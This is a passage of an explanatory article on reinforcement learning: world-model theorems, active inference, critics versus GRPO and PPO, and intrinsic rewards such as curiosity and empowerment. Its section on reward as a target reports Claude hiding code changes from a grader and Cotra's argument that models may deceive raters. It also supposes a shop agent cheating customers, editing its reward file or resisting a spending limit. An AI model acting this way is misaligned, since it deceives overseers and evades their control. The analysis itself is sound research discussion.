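The best possible agent switches at 7, so the observer estimates the probability at 7/10. By asking similar questions about other states and actions, the observer can estimate all the transition probabilities. Together these estimates form a world model, obtained entirely from the agent's policy.

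More orders make the estimate finer. With 100 orders, the best possible agent switches at 73. A higher failure rate makes the estimate less certain. With ten orders and a δ of 0.2, an agent could still choose "more than k" at 7 and switch only at 8. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never larger than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate and n is the depth of the goals. Ten orders make a goal of depth 21, because each involves two sub-goals and the opening commitment adds one. With P at 0.73 and δ at 0.2, the guaranteed error is at most 0.16. For 100 orders, at depth 201, it is at most 0.05. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore contain an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals.

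The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices. This fits Sutton's emphasis on delayed results, although longer-term goals here require knowledge of the environment rather than a prediction of reward.

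Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. The test was tiny, but it suggests that researchers can recover a model from an agent's choices even when the agent fails at some goals.

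### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act with some randomness and see only part of their situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act with some randomness, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, so an observer could learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents, much simpler goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover a model.

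One caveat to the extension to hidden states is that Cifuentes still defines goals in terms of the real state of the world, even when the agent can't see it. An agent may then reach a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the real probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on those probabilities.

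*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent does well on average, rather than on every goal. Nayebi proves that to do well without seeing the full state, an agent must remember whatever distinguishes situations that call for different predictions. If the agent faces a mixture of conditions, it must also keep track of which condition it is in. Nayebi compares such internal variables to simple functions of emotion, which recalls Sutskever's suggestion about people. But these variables record what kind of situation the agent is in, and the proof doesn't require them to predict a return.

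Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal cannot keep to one failure rate on goals of every depth. They therefore certify knowledge of one transition at a time. For example, a shop assistant might understand its main supplier well but be wrong about parts of the business that its plans never involve.

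### From a world model to a chance of success

In all these proofs, the agent gets its goal from outside, so they don't explain where a goal comes from. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier theorems treat an agent as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, and recover the world model by changing that input. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

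The following argument is an inference from the theorem, not part of it. If a policy contains a model of the environment, and the agent also has a goal, then together they contain enough information to calculate the chance of success. That chance is effectively a value function, because if the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of reaching the goal. An agent that can pursue many distant goals therefore contains, at least approximately, the information that a critic would have to learn.

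The approximation can be poor over long sequences. If the model estimates the supplier's reliability as 0.70 when it is really 0.73, it predicts a 2.8% chance of ten on-time deliveries in a row, but the true chance is 4.3%.

More importantly, nothing proves that the agent ever makes this calculation. It could instead look up each action in an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal, filled in by someone who knew all the probabilities. The theorem would still apply, because it covers any policy that satisfies the regret bound, however the policy works inside. An observer could recover the world model from the table and use it to calculate the chance of success, but the agent itself would make no predictions.

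Such a table would be impossibly large for a real shop, and a neural network that performs equally well may need to make some predictions to save space. This is a practical argument, and researchers would have to look inside the network to confirm it. The agent's choices between two alternatives do show that it can tell which is more likely to succeed, at least when the difference is large. This is the closest the theorem comes to Sutton's third premise, that an agent needs a present estimate of later success. But an agent can rank two options without assigning a numerical chance of success to either.

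The theorem doesn't require learning during use either, since the policy can stay fixed throughout. Richens and colleagues argue that agents will need some learning during use where they can't learn a good enough model beforehand. This supports Sutton's view that the world is too big to teach in advance. But the missing knowledge is about how the environment works, which an agent can learn without reward.

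### Preferred observations instead of reward

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward signal. Instead, the agent has a probabilistic model of what it will observe, which assigns high probability to the observations it prefers, such as a healthy body temperature. The agent acts to bring these observations about. It favours plans that should lead to them and plans that should reduce its uncertainty about the world.

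Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel applied the idea to the mountain-car problem in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009). In this problem, a car with a weak engine must first back away from its target to build up enough speed to climb to it. Their agent solved the problem without a reward or a value function. It first experienced an altered environment that led the car to the target, and then acted to fulfil the expectations it had formed there. This is a counterexample to the claim that only a reward learner can accept a setback now to get a result later.

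The usual reply is that preferring an observation is equivalent to being rewarded for it. Suppose an agent that runs a shop has a preferred probability of 0.8 for observing a profit and 0.2 for observing a loss. Leaving aside the value of information, active inference scores each observation by the natural logarithm of its preferred probability, which is −0.22 for a profit and −1.61 for a loss. A plan with a 90% chance of profit scores −0.36 on average, and a plan with a 50% chance scores −0.92. A reinforcement learning agent with rewards of −0.22 and −1.61 would rank the plans the same way.

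In *Reward Maximization through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues found that the standard form of active inference chooses the reward-maximising action when it plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further ahead. A later version, which also accounts for what the agent will believe at each future step, can maximise reward over any finite number of steps.

Defenders of active inference can answer that the theory already includes the value of information, whereas a reinforcement learning designer has to add it as an intrinsic reward. They can also point out that the agent calculates its own scores, so nobody has to send it a reward. Both points are fair, but they concern where the score comes from. The agent still predicts how well a plan will satisfy its preferences, and those preferences still need a source, whether evolution, a designer or earlier experience.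 The theory therefore weakens the case that agents must receive rewards much more than the case that they must evaluate the future.

### Being trained by reward and pursuing it

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that people wrongly assume an agent trained with reward will want reward. In common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward.

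Turner gives the example of an agent whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the agent puts rubbish in a bin. The agent is probably processing information about the rubbish and the bin then, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. This doesn't imply that the agent will try to get the button pressed.

Training a shop assistant in a simulator raises the same issue. Suppose the reward is the final balance, which the training software reads from a file. The assistant might learn to stock popular products, to make money by any available means, or to increase the number in the file. As long as honest trading is the only way to increase the number, the assistant may earn the same reward whichever of these it learns. The three tendencies lead to different behavior when it gets a chance to cheat a customer or edit the file.

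One reply is that training will favour the pursuit of reward wherever the scoring is imperfect. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model trained on human feedback would learn to do whatever earned high ratings, including deceiving its raters when that worked better than honesty. The earlier cases in which Claude hid code changes from an automated grader show that training can produce behaviour directed at the scorer, but not whether the model wanted a high score or had learned a narrower habit of satisfying graders. Turner's argument also applies here, because training can strengthen cheating only if the agent first tries it.

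Another reply depends on how the agent is built. Turner's argument is most convincing for a policy that chooses actions directly, such as a language model trained with GRPO. An agent that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is designed to pursue predicted reward. Dawid and LeCun's proposed agent works this way, with costs in place of rewards. Even such an agent pursues its own prediction, which may differ from the reward its designers intended.

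Turner's distinction also matters for prompted agents. A model that receives no reward while it runs a shop may still pursue a goal it learned from earlier rewards or from human text.

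## Do learning agents do better when they predict reward?

The proofs don't settle whether agents learn faster when they predict reward, as Sutskever claims they do. Most of the early evidence comes from games, where an agent can play millions of times and no one can dispute the final score.

### From backgammon to Minecraft

Temporal-difference learning had its first famous success in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes how a neural network estimated the outcome from each position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. The program trained by playing against itself, and after each move it shifted the previous estimate towards the new one. After 1.5 million training games, it lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

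Pollack and Blair (1998) questioned how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to its learning method. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, they made random changes to a similar network, played the changed version against the original, and moved the weights slightly towards the changed version if it won. The network scored positions but was not trained to predict results. It became a respectable player, though Tesauro replied that it was still much weaker than TD-Gammon. The evidence from backgammon therefore suggested that prediction helps a lot but isn't indispensable.

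AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, predicted the result of a game in two ways. A value network estimated the winner from the position on the board, and the program also simulated quick games to the end and counted the wins. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the version using both methods won at least 95% of its games against versions using only one. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without using records of human games. A single network was trained to predict the final result and to choose the moves that a search through possible continuations had favoured.

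AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to search. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) present in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learned a world model instead. To plan, MuZero only needed this model to predict the next reward, the value of the position and the policy's choice of move, so the model didn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a record on 57 Atari video games.

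DreamerV3 learns a fuller world model, which also reconstructs what the agent sees. The agent practises in imagined sequences of about 15 steps inside the model, and a critic estimates the rewards that would follow each sequence. In *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. An episode could last 36,000 steps, but the agent also got a reward for each earlier item it needed, such as wood and an iron pickaxe.

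These systems all predict reward, and they did things that no earlier program could. But the programs they beat often had value functions too, which weakens the evidence that value functions made the difference. For example, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method with a critic, was compared with DreamerV3 and found no diamonds. When Hafner and colleagues removed parts of DreamerV3's training signal, the world model turned out to depend more on reconstructing what the agent saw than on predicting reward and value. This supports LeCun's view that most of an agent's knowledge can come from observation, although DreamerV3 still used its critic to turn that knowledge into a policy.

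### What a machine chose to predict

People designed the value functions in all these systems. A more neutral test is to let a computer search for a learning rule and see whether the rule it finds involves predicting reward.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), agents produced a list of numbers with no assigned meaning alongside each action. A second network determined how to update both the policy and these numbers, and the researchers adjusted that network until the agents it trained collected more reward. The numbers came to work much like a value function, which predicts future reward, and the second network learned to update earlier predictions using later ones, as temporal-difference learning does.

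*Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a larger version, which produced a rule that beat the best human-designed ones, including MuZero's, on the Atari games. The agents again made predictions without labels, which the researchers examined afterwards. These predictions tended to jump shortly before a reward arrived or before a change in how evenly the policy spread probability across its possible next actions. They also contained information about large upcoming rewards that the policy and an ordinary value function captured less well.

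Every agent in the *Nature* study was also given a conventional value function, so the study can't show that a search would arrive at value functions unaided. The 2020 study is better evidence on that point, although its agents trained in much simpler environments. Both searches favoured whatever raised the agents' reward within a limited period of training, so they would have favoured fast learning. The results suggest that predicting reward is a good way to learn quickly, and that a single return may not be the best thing to predict.

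### Learning from the final score alone

An agent can also learn without predicting anything. Under the REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the agent completes an attempt and then all of its actions are made more likely in proportion to the final score. This is a policy-gradient method, which estimates how to change the policy's weights to raise the expected reward. The estimate is noisy because a good result also reinforces any bad actions taken along the way, but these errors cancel out over many attempts.

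Evolution strategies do not evaluate individual actions. They make many copies of a policy, change each copy's weights slightly at random, run every copy to the end of its task, and move the original weights towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans et al., 2017) compared this approach with a standard method that uses a critic on 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28. They needed between three and ten times as much play to match the other method's results, but could spread the work over hundreds of processors.

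Salimans and colleagues argued that their method suits long tasks. An evolution strategy only requires identifying which change to the weights mattered, however long the attempt lasts, while a policy-gradient method requires identifying which of perhaps thousands of actions mattered. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that 30 changed copies per round were enough to train language models, even with their billions of weights, and that the method beat two standard reinforcement learning methods on an arithmetic puzzle.

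The most influential method without a critic is GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The +1 and −1 in the earlier example of four attempts are advantages, which measure how far a result is above or below what was expected, here in standard deviations. If only one of the four attempts succeeds, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful answer is 5,000 tokens long and 2,000 of them follow a mistaken idea, the update makes those 2,000 tokens more likely too. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

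Despite these drawbacks, GRPO worked well. In *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues used it to train a base model, sampling 16 attempts at each question and rewarding mainly correct final answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that an agent can improve at tasks with a delayed reward without a learned value function.

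### Why critics went out of fashion

The DeepSeek researchers had practical reasons for dropping the critic. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, pointed out that a critic is usually another model about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token, because the reward normally arrives only at the last one. The R1 paper added that the early part of a long answer can be a poor guide to the result, which is the difficulty Patel raised with Sutskever.

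Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report in *VinePPO* that the critic for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 112 gigabytes of memory during training, which doubles the total. They also tested how accurate the critic's predictions were, using DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics. They had the model finish each partial solution 256 times and treated the share of correct answers as the true value.

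The critic looked well trained by the usual statistical measure, but many of its predictions were wrong. It rated some hopeless partial solutions as promising and vice versa, and its errors grew as the solutions got longer. For most of the training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. A critic can therefore track the overall difficulty of problems quite well and still be almost useless for telling a good step from a bad one.

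Kazemnejad and colleagues improved the predictions without using a critic. Their method, VinePPO, returns to an intermediate point in a solution, has the model finish it nine times, and uses the average score as the value of that point. If three of the nine attempts starting just before a step succeed, and six of the nine starting just after it do, the step gets an advantage of +0.33. Each round of training takes longer than with PPO, but they found that the 7-billion-weight model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and a smaller model, RhoMath 1.1B, did so in a third of the time. VinePPO also reached higher final accuracy than GRPO.

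VinePPO's results thus support estimating value, but not with a badly trained critic. The method works because a computer can return to any point in a text by feeding the same words back into the model. A shop assistant can't repeatedly restart a negotiation with a supplier from the same point, so any estimate has to come from a critic that has learned from similar situations in the past.

Even GRPO uses the group's average score to estimate the model's expected score on a problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe a similar average, used in a related method, as a value estimate for the starting point only. Such an average shows whether an attempt went better than usual, but not where it went right or wrong.

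### Repairing the critic

Much of the trouble with critics came from how developers trained them. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on its critic. At λ = 1, PPO compares the actual final score with what the critic predicted at each token. At lower settings, it partly replaces the final score with the critic's later predictions. This is called bootstrapping, and it is the approach used in the temporal-difference example with A and B.

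With λ at the common setting of 0.95, a final reward has a direct weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). In an answer of several thousand tokens, the training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, explains that this decay also hampers the critic's training. Developers also often start the critic from a model built to score finished answers, which biases its estimates for unfinished ones. In the R1 paper, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics with λ at 0.95 but came close to it with λ at 1.

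Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, addressed both problems. They trained the critic before using it, let it learn from actual final scores, and raised λ for longer answers. With the Qwen2.5-32B model, VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME. DAPO, an improved form of GRPO, had scored 50 with the same model, DeepSeek's version had scored 47, and ordinary PPO scored 5.

VAPO also included several improvements unrelated to the critic, so its 10-point lead over DAPO doesn't measure the value of the critic alone. The tests in which Yue and colleagues removed one change at a time are more informative. The score fell from 60 to 11 without the critic's early training, and to 33 without separate λ settings for the critic and the policy. Both scores are well below those of the methods without a critic. Although a model can learn better with a good critic than with none, a bad critic can make it learn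 much worse.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent solving a mathematics problem writes one long answer and gets its score within minutes. An agent that searches the web or operates software may take dozens of turns, each a complete message or a request to use a tool, before it gets a score.

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared methods on tasks of this kind. They found that a trained critic's predictions changed mostly between turns. For example, the predicted chance of success stayed fairly steady within a search request and changed when the results came back. Their method, MPO, therefore calculates an advantage for each whole turn and then adjusts it for individual tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt, except for Automation Bench, where it shows the benchmark's own first-attempt score.

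| Model | Task | GRPO (no critic) | PPO (critic) | MPO (critic, by turn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 39.3 | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Assistant questions (GAIA) | 33.9 | 31.7 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Automation Bench | 4.3 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 41.8 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | Assistant questions (GAIA) | 31.0 | 35.7 | 43.4 |
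| Qwen3-30B | Automation Bench | 5.0 | 14.2 | 15.0 |

An ordinary critic made little difference on some tasks, and on GAIA the smaller model did slightly worse with one. But on Automation Bench, both models scored more than twice as high with a critic. MPO did best throughout, but part of its lead comes from a change in how it updates the policy. Without that change, the smaller model scored 45.7 on web research, still well above PPO. Ren and colleagues plotted only one training run per method and model size and chose the best version from each run, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

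A learner can also give credit to individual steps without a critic. *TRCA* (2026) describes a method called GiGPO, which compares what several attempts did next after reaching the same situation. If four attempts reach the same checkout page, for example, the learner can compare their next clicks. This only works if attempts pass through identical situations.

### Why the number of attempts matters

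Most of these studies compare methods at a single batch size (the number of attempts the learner collects before each update). Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, suspected that this explained some of the conflicting results. They did more than 1,200 training runs at different batch sizes, using GRPO and several versions of PPO with the same rule for updating the policy.

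Their longest task for a language model was to operate a computer by typing commands for up to 64 turns. Hidden tests checked the result. Each run updated a Qwen3.5-4B model 200 times. Before training, the model averaged 18.0% on two benchmarks. The two versions of PPO in the table differ in how much they rely on the critic's later predictions.

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, more reliance on critic | PPO, less reliance on critic |
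|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic improved results by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches but made no clear difference with the largest. PPO did about as well after 25,600 attempts as GRPO did after 102,400. The pattern was the same in mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, where the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points with four attempts per update, but GRPO was level or ahead with 1,024.

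Wei and colleagues explain this by looking at the direction in which each update moves the weights. An estimate of the best direction can be wrong because it is noisy or because it is biased. Collecting more attempts reduces noise but not bias. They approximate how closely an update matches the best direction as

match ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is how well the estimate would match with unlimited attempts. A match of 1 is perfect. A critic usually lowers ν, because it filters out some of the luck in the final score. But if the learner relies on the critic's later predictions, the critic's mistakes also lower c.

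As an invented example, suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a method without one has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 16 attempts per update, the match is 0.30 with the critic and 0.20 without it. With 1,024 attempts, it is 0.76 with the critic and 0.85 without it. The two methods have the same match at about 433 attempts.

Longer tasks add noise, because one final score has to guide more actions. In a simulated running robot, the measured noise for GRPO rose from 144 when an attempt lasted five steps to 4,032 when it lasted 200. With five steps, GRPO had overtaken every version of PPO by the time each update used 16 attempts. With 200 steps, the versions of PPO that relied less on bootstrapping were still ahead at 65,536 attempts per update. De Oliveira and colleagues concluded in *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) that learned critics remain essential for long control tasks.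 The newer results suggest that critics are not essential for many of these tasks, since larger batches often close the gap between GRPO and PPO. But the results also confirm that this gap widens as tasks get longer.

In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also tried a version of PPO without bootstrapping. It compared the final score with the critic's prediction at each step and never used one prediction to correct another. It did almost exactly as well as the version that bootstrapped lightly. The benefit in these tasks therefore came from having a prediction to compare the result with, rather than from the step-by-step rewards that Sutton emphasises. However, every attempt in these tasks ended with a score. An agent that can't wait for the end still needs bootstrapping, because it has to learn from its later predictions.

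### Rare successes and expensive attempts

When success is rare, a method that relies on final scores can have nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no successes, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. If the model solves it 0.1% of the time, that chance rises to 98%.

A critic can sometimes help an agent learn from failures. Suppose all four of a shop assistant's attempts to sign a supplier fail, but in one of them it gets a meeting and then loses the deal by misquoting a price. A critic might raise the predicted chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 after the meeting and lower it to 0 after the mistake. Getting the meeting then has an advantage of +0.4 and misquoting the price has one of −0.5, even though every attempt scored 0. But the critic must already have learned from successes elsewhere that meetings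 tend to lead to deals. A critic trained only on failures will correctly predict 0 everywhere and give no help.

The agent then needs more successes or another source of reward, such as a bonus for discovering something new. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) made successes more common by having the environment sometimes give the model hints during training, such as which room to enter. Their model, Qwen3-4B, could initially complete 3.9% of a set of simulated school science experiments. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 28.9%, so even a low success rate was enough to start learning. Training with hints raised it to 34.4% in tests without hints.

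The amount of computation each attempt takes also matters. In the computer tasks, Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO with 128 attempts per update needed 91 hours of processor time to do about as well as GRPO did in 342 hours with 512. They left out about 50 hours spent training the critic beforehand, because several runs shared it, but PPO still needs far less processor time with those hours included. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. Sutskever's phrase "just more slowly" is therefore not always right, because training a critic can be a waste of effort when attempts are plentiful and take little computation.

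The comparison may make the critic look better than it is, because during training it could see the hidden tests and the correct final state of the computer, which a critic in a real shop could not. In mathematics, removing the critic's access to the answers made little difference, but the researchers didn't repeat this check on the computer tasks.

All these experiments let the agent start again thousands of times. REINFORCE, evolution strategies and GRPO show that with that many attempts, an agent can learn without a learned value function, even when the reward comes late. A real shop produces only one annual result a year, so an agent that learns only from that result can't improve until the year is over. To improve sooner, it needs earlier rewards, such as daily profit, or a prediction of the final result that it can check and correct along the way. Alternatively, it can learn beforehand,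 in a simulator or from other people's experience, which is how developers produce the language models that run shops today.

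## Where can a reward come from if nobody supplies it?

An agent that runs a shop has to compute its own rewards if it is to get any before the year ends and no person can score every decision. Researchers have proposed several rules for doing this. Each rule still depends on something a person chose, such as a formula, a set of measurements or the world in which the agent learns, so whether a reward is self-generated is a matter of degree.

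### Built-in drives

Evolution built rewards such as the relief of thirst into animals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out that an animal's body generates all of its reward signals, so calling a reward internal doesn't explain its origin. They ask which reward a designer, or evolution, ought to build in, and treat this as a search over possible rewards.

The search needs an agent that learns in a fixed way, a range of environments and a list of candidate reward functions. It also needs a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole life. For each candidate r, the agent lives through many environments while learning from r, and each life leaves a history h. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

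r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here E is the average over environments. The agent learns from r and never receives F.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. The animal gained a point of fitness for every step it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

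Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The obvious choice is to copy the fitness function, with a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 for everything else. Rewards of this kind did very poorly. The best reward had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. It contains a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although the designer cared only about hunger. With unlimited experience, the animal's value function would have learned that water leads to food, but the animal's life was limited, and the penalty helped it learn this sooner. The negative numbers probably also helped it explore, because an action that has brought a small penalty looks worse than one the animal hasn't tried. But the size of the penalty had to be about right, because some other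 rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough.

According to a summary on Grantome of a later research grant, an agent with limited computing power may need to have goals that differ from its designer's. A shop owner who cares only about profit might still do better by rewarding an assistant for prompt replies to suppliers. If that reward were too large, the assistant might write to suppliers all day.

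A second experiment produced something more like play. The animal could open two boxes for food, which escaped unless eaten at once. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry animal slightly less whenever a box was half open. The animal learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so it was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Animals rewarded only for fitness had to start learning at that point.

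The designers contributed a lot here, even though the search picked the numbers. Singh and colleagues chose the fitness function, the list of candidates and the environments. They also ran thousands of simulated lives. Evolution can match that over many generations, but the owner of one real shop cannot.

### Rewarding surprise

Opening boxes is a useful habit only in a world with boxes. Curiosity is a more general drive, which rewards the agent for whatever its world model fails to predict. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace this use of reinforcement learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

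rₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

where xₜ is what the agent observes, aₜ is its action, and φ turns the next observation into a shorter description. The letter p stands for the probability that the world model gave to the description that followed. An event that the model thought certain earns 0, and an unlikely one earns a lot. In practice, the researchers used the squared distance between the predicted description and the real one. As the world model learns, familiar places stop paying and the agent moves on.

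They trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and looked at the game score only afterwards. They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, since in some games an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

The better of two main versions outscored an agent that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games the curious agent scored below it. Other results were more impressive. An agent trained on many parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, they became skilled at keeping the ball in play, though neither was trying to win. Their rallies grew longer until they crashed the game software.

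Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raises scores because game designers build worlds that lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the designers supplied part of the guidance through the environment. Nobody designed the wholesale drinks market this way, and a shop assistant driven only by curiosity might learn most by ordering products that no customer wants.

Curiosity is more useful when combined with another reward. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent received a reward of 1 only for reaching the last room. It never found that room without curiosity, so it had no reward to learn from. When the researchers added curiosity, the agent usually learned to reach the room every time. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity can also help when the available rewards are misleading, because the agent can ignore them while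 it discovers new skills.

### The television in the maze

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck on something that will always surprise it. Suppose the maze contains a television, and one of the agent's actions switches it at random to one of eight channels. Even a perfect world model can only give each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press earns −ln(1/8), or about 2.08, no matter how often the agent has pressed it before. Opening a door that always opens earns almost nothing once the model has learned to predict it.

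Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze. It drastically slowed learning, though with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers warn that this can happen even in a world that isn't random, because an event will be just as surprising if the agent's world model is poor or lacks information about the cause. A shop assistant with this drive might keep stocking a drink whose sales it can't predict.

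Random network distillation changes what the agent has to predict. The designer sets up a neural network with random weights and freezes it, and a second network learns to copy its output for each observation. The reward is the copying error:

r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

where g is the frozen network and ĝ is the copy. The output of g depends only on the current picture, so once the agent has seen all eight channels often enough, the television pays almost nothing, even though the next channel is still unpredictable. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), several of the same researchers added this reward to the game score in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player has to get past many dangers between one reward and the next. Their agent scored higher than the average human player without learning from human games.

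Another repair is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in the agent's prediction error:

r = e(before) − e(after)

If practice reduces the agent's surprise at a door from 1.5 to 0.5, the agent gets a reward of 1. Its surprise at the television stays at 2.08, so it gets a reward of 0. Progress is hard to measure when the errors vary by chance. The designer must decide how long to average them and which experiences to group together.

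Empowerment rewards control instead of prediction. It measures how much the agent's choice of action can tell an observer about what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here I is the mutual information, in bits, between the action A and the next state S′, and the maximum is over ways of choosing among the actions available in state s. If a remote control has eight buttons and each brings up a different channel, the agent has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of control. If every button brings up a random channel, it has none. Rewarding empowerment therefore removes the attraction to a random television, but the agent may instead be attracted to a working remote control. A shop assistant with this reward would also have a reason to hoard cash, which keeps many actions open, and to resist a spending limit.

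In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that an agent could create new goals using a higher-order objective defined by features of the agent itself, and he examines expected prediction error as a candidate. The agent might then set goals that no designer had listed, but a designer would still have chosen the objective that selects them, as a designer chooses the formula in every version of curiosity. With curiosity, the designer also has to choose φ, and when Burda and colleagues had agents predict raw pixels, curiosity worked badly in every environment.

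### Measuring results in the world

Curiosity gives an agent something to do, but a shop owner wants the agent to make money. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose training agents on grounded rewards, which come from the results of an agent's actions, such as a shop's sales, instead of on experts' predictions of how good those actions will be. They argue that an agent trained on experts' judgements can't discover strategies the experts fail to appreciate. A person can still supply a grounded reward. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report that it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

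The world contains many signals that could serve as rewards, such as profit, exam results, error rates and energy use, but it is hard to choose among them for a particular user. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would maximise this combination, while a slower process would adjust it to raise the satisfaction the user reports.

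This is close to the experiment with hunger and thirst. User satisfaction corresponds to fitness, and the learned combination of signals corresponds to the built-in reward. Silver and Sutton note the resemblance, saying that one can regard the user's feedback as the overall objective and the combined signals as an intrinsic reward that serves it. Unlike the built-in reward in the experiment, theirs changes during the agent's life.

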